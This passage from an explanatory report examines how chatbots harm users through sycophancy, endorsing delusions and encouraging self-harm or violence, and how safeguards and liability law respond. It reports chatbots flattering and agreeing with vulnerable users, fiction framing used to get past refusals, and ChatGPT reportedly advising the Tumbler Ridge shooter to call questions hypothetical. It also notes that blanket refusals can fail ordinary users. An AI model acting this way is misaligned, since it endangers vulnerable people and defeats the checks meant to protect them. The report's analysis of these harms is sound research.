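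Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on both delusions and violence. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions more often than its predecessor (62% compared with 48%) and facilitated violence slightly more. The small model Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in only 9% of replies but discouraged harm in just 5%, so a low endorsement rate does not mean a model offers much protection. The newest models in the test predate OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

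The team also varied how much of the earlier conversation GPT-5.4 could see. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. In an analysis that accounted for how the original chatbot had behaved in those messages, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building replies by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The rate of facilitating harm didn't detectably change. Longer conversations therefore seem to weaken a model's resistance to influence sooner than its refusal to help with harm, although GPT-5.4 facilitated harm so rarely that a small rise would be hard to detect.

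This is experimental evidence that conversation length changes a chatbot's behavior, but it doesn't show how length affects the user. It may overstate the effect in practice, because a newer model might have steered the conversation elsewhere long before the point where the test inserted it. It may also understate the effect, because a deployed chatbot with memory may draw on far more than 350 messages.

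### Simulated crises

Real logs are scarce, so some researchers simulate users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started with 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned them into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. Each simulated user then got worse in stages taken from clinical models. In the model for suicide, pain and hopelessness produce a wish to die, the wish grows when pain exceeds the person's connection to others, and then the person becomes able to act on it.

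Four models (GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale) replied to these users. Another model, GPT-5-mini, classified 37% of the replies as making harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely, and 10% as making no difference. In particular high-risk scenarios, some models made matters worse in more than 70% of their replies. The models generally did worse with elderly users.

The test can find faults in kinds of conversation that no volunteer has donated, such as those between a chatbot and a child with anorexia. But the simulated user gets worse because the clinical model requires it, so the test can't show that a chatbot's reply caused the next stage. The judge also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so could have missed influence that builds up slowly. The 37% is the rate of bad replies in scenarios built around harm, not the rate at which vulnerable users come to harm.

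### How many users show signs of trouble

A company can count signs of distress across its whole service. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT, which then had some 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
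| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure, that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

A small rate of false alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis. If 300 in every million users show such signs, and a detector finds 240 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of everyone else, it would flag about 740 people per million, or 0.07%, when the true rate is 0.03%. A detector that raised few false alarms but missed most of the real cases would underestimate the rate. Even clinicians who reviewed the model's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

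According to Moore and colleagues, Anthropic has published an estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people use them for emotional support, advice or companionship. This figure can't show whether Claude's users are in more or less trouble than ChatGPT's, because it counts conversations rather than users and is based on why people came rather than on signs that they are unwell.

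These figures don't measure how many people chatbots have harmed. Roughly 4 in 1,000 people in the general population have a psychotic disorder in a given year, so a service with 800 million users would have many users with such a disorder even if it had no effect on anyone. The low percentages also don't show that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT had caused one in ten of the 560,000 possible cases of psychosis or mania, that would be 56,000 people, but the total alone would not reveal it.

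### Heavy users and a month-long trial

Comparing heavy chatbot users with light users can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users are isolated, and that isolated people have a 20% chance of a mental health crisis and others a 2% chance, regardless of chatbot use. Half of the isolated people become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others. Of the 1,400 heavy users, 118 (8.4%) then have a crisis, as do 262 (3.0%) of the 8,600 light users. Heavy users are nearly three times as likely to have a crisis, although the chatbot caused none of the crises.

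Random assignment avoids this problem for the factors that researchers assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use a version of ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

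The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An earlier analysis linked the voice modes to less dependence than text, but the revised abstract reports no such effect. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

The trial doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because nobody was assigned to heavy use. The analysis accounted for how lonely participants were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The trial also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because it had no comparison group without a chatbot, and none of the assigned conditions varied how readily the chatbot agreed with people.

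Following the same people for longer helps show which change came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found almost no direct link between companionship with a chatbot at one time and well-being later (coefficient -0.05, interval -0.12 to 0.03). It instead proposes an indirect route, in which sustained companionship is associated with less human interaction, which is associated with lower well-being. This estimate covers only people who kept using chatbots, so it leaves out anyone who quit because they had recovered or become too ill.

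### Two accounts of the same evidence

According to the causal account, a chatbot that agrees with a fairly healthy person for long enough can lead them into delusion or dependence. This is possible in principle, since the sycophantic chatbot misled an ideal reasoner. The logs also include people who came to the chatbot for something ordinary. One asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters.

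Some experimental evidence supports smaller effects. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes research in which an AI that fully affirmed people's opinions made them less willing to repair real relationships and more trusting of the AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar finding. If people find their friends more tiring after talking to a chatbot, they may lose contact with those who would have challenged a false belief.

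The selection account holds that people who are lonely, manic or becoming psychotic turn to chatbots because chatbots are always available and don't get tired of them. In the chat-log study, 15 of the 19 participants mentioned a mental disorder of their own in at least five messages, and 16 repeatedly expressed isolation. The count of 15 includes self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD, and human reviewers confirmed only six of ten sampled flags. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients, all already in psychiatric care, for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

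Delusions have long involved the technology of their day. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine", with parts such as invisible wires, was controlling them. A delusion about a conscious chatbot is therefore not proof that the chatbot caused it. But unlike the machine Tausk's patients imagined, a chatbot can reply at any hour and agree that the delusion is true.

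The accounts are compatible if chatbots mainly amplify an existing risk. Someone might have become briefly paranoid anyway, but stayed paranoid for six months because the chatbot kept agreeing. The chatbot would then have caused most of the harm without starting the illness. This seems to fit the logs best, since Mehta and colleagues found that users tended to start the delusional talk and chatbots tended to keep it going. If so, an earlier diagnosis doesn't settle whether the chatbot mattered. Losing his job explains why the Daniel who ran the servers was angry in the first week, but it may not explain what he believed by the sixth week.

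### A trial that could separate the accounts

Researchers could recruit people who already use chatbots, assess their risk of psychosis, isolation and depression, and randomly give half of them a less sycophantic model for a year. The accounts predict different results:

| Account | Effect of the less sycophantic model on low-risk users | Effect on high-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots can harm anyone | Less harm | Less harm |
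| People at risk choose chatbots | None | None |
| Chatbots amplify existing risk | Little or none | Less harm |

A trial that recruited people at high risk would need far fewer than 780,000 people per group. If 10% of them would otherwise come to serious harm during the year, and the new model halved that rate, a trial with about 715 people per group would have a 95% chance of detecting the difference. The smaller trial is also easier to defend ethically than one that deliberately varies how a chatbot encourages delusions, because the comparison group would keep the product it already uses. The researchers would still need clinicians to watch for people in crisis and intervene, which would probably reduce the harm in both groups and make a difference between them harder to detect.

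Finding no difference between the groups would not prove the selection account. The harm might come from lost sleep or less time with friends, and a less flattering chatbot could take up just as much time. Researchers could test this by adding a third group paid to stay off chatbots. Participants would also have to agree not to switch to a competitor's chatbot, and those most attached to a flattering model would be the most likely to break that agreement. The main analysis should therefore compare everyone by the model they were originally given, including those who switched, because excluding them would reintroduce the selection problem.

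## Whether the same safeguards work for both

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone runs such a trial. Most safeguards against capability uplift block something, such as an answer or an account, while most of those against behavioral influence change how the chatbot talks to people. Much of the published evidence on how well they work comes from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

### Blocking answers and users

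The most familiar safeguard is refusal. Developers train the model on examples of dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that scan the user's message before the chatbot answers or the answer before the user sees it. If someone talks the chatbot into helping, a filter can still block the answer.

Identity checks allow tiered access, in which a verified security firm can get answers that an anonymous user can't. Securing the model's weights guards against theft of the model, and some safety frameworks recommend security levels for them. Account bans cut off users whom the developer catches breaking its rules.

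All of these safeguards work only if the developer can recognize dangerous content or a dangerous person. A recipe for a nerve agent is easier to recognize as dangerous than a question about network security. The Daniel who ran the servers asks for nothing forbidden, and an identity check would confirm that he is a qualified administrator, so tiered access might give him more help.

Users can also disguise what they want. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical or political talk of violence from talk that is moving towards a threat. That line seems to have moved during 2026. In April, ChatGPT answered when McHugh asked how a hired killer might avoid the police, but in July it refused every version of the question. Also in April, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) pretended to plan a mass shooting. ChatGPT resisted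 at first, then gave advice and plenty of encouragement before it stopped cooperating. Two reporters' tests can't establish a failure rate, but the Mother Jones test shows that once ChatGPT stops refusing, it can encourage a user as well as help them.

### Changing how the chatbot talks

If training on people's ratings has made a model sycophantic, a developer can counter this by rewarding consistency. For example, the developer can give the model each side's account of the same quarrel and mark the model down if it always favors whoever is telling the story.

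In the replayed conversations, Moore and colleagues found less lasting progress on sycophancy than on delusions. In excerpts chosen for sycophancy, GPT-4 Turbo was sycophantic in about 21% of replies, GPT-4o in 35.5%, and GPT-5.4 in about 21%. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer lowered its rate of delusional replies by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. University researchers made these measurements, though OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

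A chatbot responding to a delusion has to take the user's fear seriously and still reject the belief. In a sample reply that OpenAI published in October 2025, a user thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges that he is scared, says no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

Fiction can get around this safeguard, just as it can get around refusals. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that one Qwen model wrote before its replies and found that the model often justified harmful replies as role-play or creative writing. In one case it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story the user's love made it alive. If the user believes the story, a reply framed this way endorses that belief in much the same way as a direct claim of sentience.

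Other safeguards change the product around the model. A developer can stop a companion chatbot from declaring love, claiming to be conscious, or pleading with the user to stay. It can also check users' ages, through documents or guesses based on how they write, and apply stricter limits to minors. Those limits would not have applied to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who was 56. Break reminders interrupt long sessions, and referrals direct the user to a hotline, a relative or a clinician. In its October 2025 update, OpenAI expanded access to hotlines, added break reminders and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

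### What the published figures measure

OpenAI measured the October update in three ways:

| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor replies in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | Fall in poor replies (clinicians' ratings) | Replies passing OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
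| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians came from a network that OpenAI set up, and they compared the new model with GPT-4o. The other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians' lower figures therefore don't contradict the rest, but they are the only ones in which people outside the company judged the replies. The table counts only what the chatbot wrote, so it can't show what happened to users or whether break reminders or hotlines help.

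Safeguards that track risk over time came later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes training the model to read a request in light of earlier messages. It also introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes written by a separate model about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

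In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains for the model that was then ChatGPT's default were 39% and 52%, respectively. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how many responses are still unsafe. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, which would cut unsafe responses by three quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of responses unsafe.

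In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm or suicide. A rate that high can't rise by half, so the May tests must have been different from the ones behind that estimate. The May tests were presumably harder, which means the two sets of figures can't be compared to show a trend.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter because a mistaken note could make the chatbot overly cautious with a harmless user. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, but an average across those chats would barely change if the chatbot wrongly marked a few people as dangerous.

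### A question about a dose

Suppose Ruth has written to a chatbot every night for a month. She thinks her family would be better off without her, and the chatbot has agreed that they have never understood her. Tonight she asks how much of her prescribed sleeping medicine would be dangerous.

If the chatbot says only that it can't help with that, it withholds the number but doesn't address the effect of having agreed with Ruth for a month. She still thinks her family would be better off, and she may take the refusal as another rejection. She may also get the number anyway, if she can find it elsewhere in a minute.

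The chatbot might instead tell her warmly that she matters, give her a hotline number, and then answer the question. This reply works against the belief but still gives her the information. Adam Raine's parents allege that a chatbot did something similar, giving him help-line numbers and then detailed answers. An evaluator who scored only the reply's tone, or only whether it mentioned a hotline, would pass the reply.

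A better reply would withhold the number, disagree that her family would be better off, ask her directly whether she is thinking of suicide, and urge her to contact someone tonight. Models don't reliably do all of this. In the replays, GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm but often failed to discourage self-harm, so a developer that tested only whether the model gives dangerous instructions would have found almost nothing to fix.

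Suppose another user asks the same question because her father accidentally took his tablets twice. A bare refusal could delay his treatment. The chatbot can instead send her to a poison center, where a person can ask what happened and tell her what to do. That is also a reasonable answer for Ruth, since whoever takes the call may notice that something else is wrong.

Only the earlier messages distinguish the two women, which is a good reason to track risk over a whole conversation. But that only helps if the chatbot identified Ruth's messages as warning signs when she sent them. If it spent the month agreeing with her, the same fault that fed her belief might have kept it from detecting the danger.

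### Tumbler Ridge

When a chatbot can't persuade someone to seek help, the company can still call the police. OpenAI faced that choice in June 2025. Its automated review system had flagged extensive activity by a ChatGPT user who was describing scenarios involving gun violence (Mother Jones, 2026). *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) says that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Some staff debated whether to tell the police, but McHugh writes that about a dozen employees suggested doing so. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and OpenAI banned the account.

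On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Her victims were her mother, her brother, five students and an educational assistant.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company has a system for detecting banned users who return. But the company found her second account only after her name became public. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) summarizes a Mother Jones article, based on undisclosed sources, which reports that ChatGPT gave her tactical information through that account and advised her on getting around its safeguards by calling her questions hypothetical. Owen's *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply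 disturbing'* (2026) describes a later Mother Jones article, which reports that ChatGPT praised a gun part she had 3D-printed and helped her fix it.

If those reports are right, the chatbot offered both help and approval after the company had judged the user too dangerous to keep. Safety summaries, had they existed, might not have changed this, because a new account presumably starts without the old one's notes unless the company connects the two. A ban also stops the company from seeing whether a person's vague interest in violence is turning into a plan.

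O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. Under the new criteria, a user can count as an imminent risk without having discussed a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, local helplines for users in distress, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. Work on the criteria began several months before the letter, and so before the shooting, but O'Leary doesn't say when they took effect. A company that loosens its criteria could also apply them to accounts it had already banned, which might have led OpenAI to review this one again.

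OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Nobody can know whether alerting the police would have prevented the attack, because that depends on what they would have found eight months earlier and what the law would have let them do.

Referral has worked better when the user made the plan explicit. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a man who repeatedly entered detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged him, the company told the FBI, and the police arrested him. The named target made this case much easier than one about violent scenarios.

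Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI justified a high threshold for referring users to police by saying that a police visit to a user's home can be distressing. Some of the caution also makes sense because attackers are so rare that even a small error rate can produce far more false referrals than correct ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a billion users are planning a serious attack. A low threshold catches 80 of them but also refers 1 in 10,000 of the other users, so only about 1 referral in 1,250 concerns a real attacker. A high threshold wrongly refers only 1 in a million, which improves the ratio to about 1 in 34, but it misses 70 of the 100 attackers. OpenAI has lowered its threshold, but O'Leary gives no figures from which outsiders could judge by how much.

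In their lawsuits, the families blame OpenAI both for not telling the police and for a chatbot that neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to real-world help (Michigan Public, 2026). A police referral can interrupt a plan whether the user brought it to the chatbot or formed it there. But it comes late as a protection against influence, because a user has to reveal a dangerous intention before anyone can report it, and the Daniel who ran the servers might never have revealed one.

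Police referral also covers only some victims. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes a protocol in which human reviewers can report threats against others to the police, while users who talk about suicide get support resources.

The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California has ordered the shooter's chat logs to be released on December 8. The order treats the two kinds of content differently, withholding the advice on explosives and other weapons but making the rest public. The judge rejected OpenAI's privacy arguments and noted that a central issue is how ChatGPT answered someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". An age check would have added little if she had already told the chatbot she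 was a minor.

### Privacy and downloaded models

Tracking conversations and referring users both require a person or program to read what people write in confidence. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that reviewers at outside companies read millions of chats without consent. Even if the suit fails, people who expect a stranger to read their messages may stop mentioning suicide or violent thoughts, and the safeguards depend on those disclosures.

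The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) discusses the question with Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, and warns that automatic reporting is more complicated than it sounds. A chatbot company that couldn't read its users' messages could still train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but it couldn't review a flagged account or decide whether to call the police. Filters against uplift can often work on one message at a time, so they intrude less on privacy than safeguards that need a month of someone's private conversations.

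Developers lose most of these controls when they release a model's weights for anyone to download. A determined user seeking uplift can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it where no company can filter the answers or ban the account. On the influence side, users usually don't remove safeguards themselves. A lonely person, for example, downloads a companion app and uses it as its maker built it. The model's training against sycophancy may survive, but the app's maker has to add any break reminders, hotlines or conversation tracking. OpenAI could replace a flawed version of ChatGPT for everyone within weeks, but nobody can recall copies of a downloaded model.

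### Safeguards for both channels

Some safeguards protect against both uplift and influence, though seldom equally well:

| Safeguard | Against uplift | Against influence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Strong where experts can describe the danger | Weak |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Useful | Weak, except for age checks |
| Security of model weights | Useful | Weak |
| Account bans | Until the user opens another account | End the conversations but not the belief |
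| Training against sycophancy | Indirect | Probably strong |
| Tracking risk over time | Promising | Promising |
| Referral to other people | Only if someone notices a plan | Useful if the user accepts it |

Training against sycophancy also helps limit uplift. People often justify a dangerous request, as the woman in the North Carolina suit allegedly did, and a less agreeable chatbot may be harder to convince.

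Tracking earlier messages is the best candidate for a shared safeguard. OpenAI says its model uses the same earlier messages to decide whether to refuse details and whether to calm the user down. The company says it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where Klempner has already urged developers to judge whole conversations. But it built the current version for acute danger, which the system might not recognize in Daniel's complaints about his managers until he asked about the backups.

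A trial could test whether the same safeguards work for both channels by randomly assigning simulated users to a chatbot with a stricter filter, conversation tracking, both, or neither. Each user would start with a grievance or a despairing belief and later ask for something dangerous. Judges would record separately whether the chatbot supplied usable details and whether it left the belief unchallenged. If tracking alone improved both results, it would count as a safeguard for both channels.

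If tracking cut the share of conversations with an unchallenged belief from 30% to 20%, a study of about 960 conversations in total would have a 95% chance of detecting the drop. It would take roughly four times as many to find out whether the two safeguards strengthen each other, which is worth knowing because the channels can multiply each other's harm. The next study would need real users, since simulated users can't recover or get worse. The staggered release that could measure serious harm would also work for studying tracking, with every existing safeguard left in place. The company could later ask users in both groups how they were and whether they had talked to anyone.

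The simulated users should also include nurses, novelists and worried relatives with ordinary reasons for asking. A chatbot that answered every sad message with a warning and a hotline number might score well on both measures but be of little use to these users.

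## Who is legally responsible for instructions and for encouragement

If safeguards fail and someone is harmed, the victim or a bereaved family may sue the developer for damages. No American appeals court seems to have decided whether a developer is liable for what its chatbot wrote, so lawyers on both sides argue from older cases about people, books and websites. Those cases treat instructions and encouragement differently, mainly because of the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It protects most speech from government punishment and limits when courts can award damages for speech.

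### Liability for instructions

The best-known case about instructions involved a manual for contract killers, which James Perry followed in 1993. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) describes how his victims' relatives sued the manual's publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting murder.

The trial judge ruled for Paladin. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judge found the book "morally repugnant" but noted that Perry had bought it a year before the murders and that nothing in it commanded anyone to kill immediately. In 1997 a federal appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that someone who knowingly helps with a crime can't escape liability just because the help came in words. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal. The publisher later settled.

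Families suing chatbot companies can cite this precedent, but Paladin had made the relatives' case much easier to argue. To get an early ruling on free speech, it accepted for the purposes of its motion that it had known that criminals would use the book, and that it would be liable unless the First Amendment protected it completely. OpenAI has made no such admission about ChatGPT. The case also concerned encouragement as well as instructions, because the appeals court objected to the book's "palpable entreaties to violent crime".

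Twitter v. Taamneh, a unanimous 2023 Supreme Court decision, shows how hard it is to prove aiding and abetting without such admissions. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law that covers anyone who knowingly provides "substantial assistance". Islamic State had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and their algorithms had recommended its posts. The Court held that this wasn't enough, because an aider must consciously take part in the wrong and help it succeed. The companies had treated Islamic State much like any other user and had no particular connection to the nightclub attack.

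A chatbot developer is in a weaker position than Twitter in one respect, because its own product generates the help for an individual user. The Court also left room for liability where a business supplies unusually dangerous goods. But a company that answers millions of questions a day seldom knows what any one user is planning. The Tumbler Ridge families have a better argument than most about what the company knew, because OpenAI employees had reviewed some of the shooter's messages, but suspecting that a user is dangerous still falls well short of consciously taking part in her crime.

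### Liability for encouragement

Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969) set the test for when a state can punish someone for encouraging a crime. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence after he spoke at a rally about possible revenge against the government. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state can punish such advocacy only if the speaker means to bring about imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it.

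A chatbot's encouragement would rarely meet this test. The Daniel who ran the servers used a chatbot that agreed with him for six weeks before he believed that his managers deserved to suffer, so for most of that time nothing was imminent. The company that made the chatbot also did not intend him to wipe anything. The test was designed for public agitators, and it hardly covers slow, private influence.

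Commonwealth v. Carter is the main example of a conviction for encouragement. Michelle Carter, a Massachusetts teenager, urged her boyfriend by text message to kill himself. On the day he died he called her with second thoughts, and she told him to get back into his truck, which was filling with carbon monoxide. Her crime was involuntary manslaughter, which requires recklessness but not intent to kill. In 2017 a court sentenced her to 15 months in prison, according to McHugh. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and held that the First Amendment didn't protect words that were themselves the means of committing the crime.

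The trial judge held Carter responsible for telling her boyfriend to get back in the truck and then not calling for help, rather than for the long series of encouraging messages. The judge reasoned that the boyfriend had broken the chain of causation himself when he got out. A claimant who relies on the case would therefore want to find a similar moment in the chat log, when the user hesitated and the chatbot urged them to go ahead. The message in which ChatGPT allegedly asked Adam Raine not to leave a warning sign for his family comes close, though he didn't die that day.

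### State v. Melchert-Dinkel

The Minnesota Supreme Court had to compare the two acts directly, because one statute banned both. The statute, as quoted by the legal commentary site Verdict (2014), applied to anyone who "intentionally advises, encourages, or assists another in taking the other's own life". It allowed up to 15 years in prison. William Melchert-Dinkel had answered posts on suicide websites. According to Justia's *State v. Melchert-Dinkel*, he encouraged people to hang themselves and falsely claimed he would die too. Two of the people he wrote to, Mark Drybrough and Nadia Kajouji, killed themselves.

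A lower appeals court had upheld the whole statute, calling speech that advises, encourages or assists suicide "an integral part" of harmful conduct that the state opposes (text reproduced by FindLaw). The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed. Suicide was not a crime in Minnesota, so encouraging it could not be part of a crime or an incitement to one. The court therefore asked whether each ban was narrow enough to serve the state's interest in preserving life. *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (Anderson, 2014) held that the ban on assisting was narrow enough but the bans on advising and encouraging were not.

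Assisting a suicide is more closely connected to the death than encouraging one. Assisting means providing what a person needs for suicide, which can include explaining a method. A ban on encouragement would also cover someone who argues for a right to die, or who tells a dying friend that suicide can be a reasonable choice. The court removed "advises" and "encourages" from the statute and sent the case back for a finding on whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted anyone.

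He had lied to both victims about his own plans, but the trial judge convicted him of assisting only Drybrough, to whom he had given instructions. Kajouji had died by another method, so the judge convicted him of attempting to assist her, and an appeals court later overturned that conviction.

According to Verdict, a dissent would have gone further and barred the state from applying even the ban on assisting to a person whose only involvement was speech. Minnesota courts did not adopt that view. In a later case against Final Exit, which advocates a right to die, the trial judge told the jury that assisting could include words directed at a particular person that enable a suicide. Expressing moral views or offering general comfort was not enough. The jury convicted, according to the legal research service Midpage.

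The technical answers that ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine look like assistance under Minnesota's standard, and its alleged statements of sympathy with his wish to die look like encouragement. The request to hide the warning sign doesn't clearly fit either term.

The decision binds only Minnesota's courts, and the statute applies to people who act intentionally, so the decision can't control a civil suit in California. But it gives a chatbot company some support for arguing that the First Amendment protects encouragement more strongly than instructions.

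### English law

In England and Wales, the same offence covers both instructions and encouragement. The Suicide Act 1961, as amended in 2009, covers any act "capable of encouraging or assisting" another person's suicide, if done with that intention. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone died. The Serious Crime Act 2007 similarly covers encouraging or assisting crimes in general, and the Online Safety Act 2023 covers encouraging or assisting serious self-harm.

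An English court could have convicted Melchert-Dinkel without sorting his messages into instructions and encouragement. This makes the English offence easier to apply to conversations that mix the two, but the offence also covers more speech, including some that Minnesota's court thought a state should not punish.

Combining the two acts doesn't solve the problem of intent, however. The offences require a person who intends to encourage or assist, or in some cases believes they are doing so. A developer that never wanted its users to die lacks that intention, and a chatbot is not a person who can be prosecuted.

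### What a claimant has to prove

Most suits against chatbot companies are civil, and claimants usually combine negligence and strict product liability claims. To prove negligence, they must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Under strict product liability, they don't have to show carelessness, but they must show that a defect in the product caused the injury. The defect may be a flawed design or a missing warning.

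| Element | Complaint about instructions | Complaint about encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company should have foreseen dangerous use | The company's own design created or increased the danger |
| Defect or knowledge | A filter failed, or staff knew enough to cut the user off | Features such as flattery made the product unsafe |
| Causation | The user would not have managed the same harm with other help | The user would not have formed or kept the intention anyway |
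| The user's own choice | A deliberate crime may break the chain, unless it was foreseeable | The choice counts for less if the chatbot distorted it |

A duty is easiest to establish when the company created the danger. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. California's Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had foreseeably encouraged reckless driving, and rejected the station's free-speech defense. The station contributed to the death through influence, and the teenagers' own bad driving did not break the chain of causation.

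People generally have no duty to stop someone else from causing harm, or to warn about them, unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable victim must take reasonable steps to protect that victim. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the same court held that church counselors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had advised. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may see it as a therapist, but its maker could argue that its role is closer to that of the church counselors.

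The Tumbler Ridge families are asking a federal court to recognize a duty to report. Their seven suits also accuse OpenAI of providing a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public. The court might find no duty to report, because Tarasoff concerned an identifiable victim and published reports about the shooter's first ChatGPT account describe violent scenarios without naming a target. The families could then still argue that the product helped her. In the Florida State litigation, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360.

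The defendant's knowledge is central to a claim of negligent entrustment, which typically applies to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists it first among the claims of a woman who says her ex-boyfriend is a danger to her and would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, the day it says it first learned of the situation, and that she sued the next day. Her lawyer says OpenAI had refused to act for months. The claim may depend on when OpenAI first knew of the situation.

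Causation again depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI's defense that its information was widely available is an argument that the Florida State shooter would have managed just as well without it. When a complaint is about encouragement, the company argues that the user already had the intention, as it does when it says Adam Raine had been suicidal for years. That is not a complete defense, because under a long-standing rule defendants must take their victims as they find them, so someone who makes an existing illness worse can be liable for the additional harm. If chatbots mainly amplify existing risks, this rule may matter more than any other in these cases.

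Companies can also argue that the user's free choice broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept this when the user committed a deliberate crime, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A developer that leaves out a filter against attack planning would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

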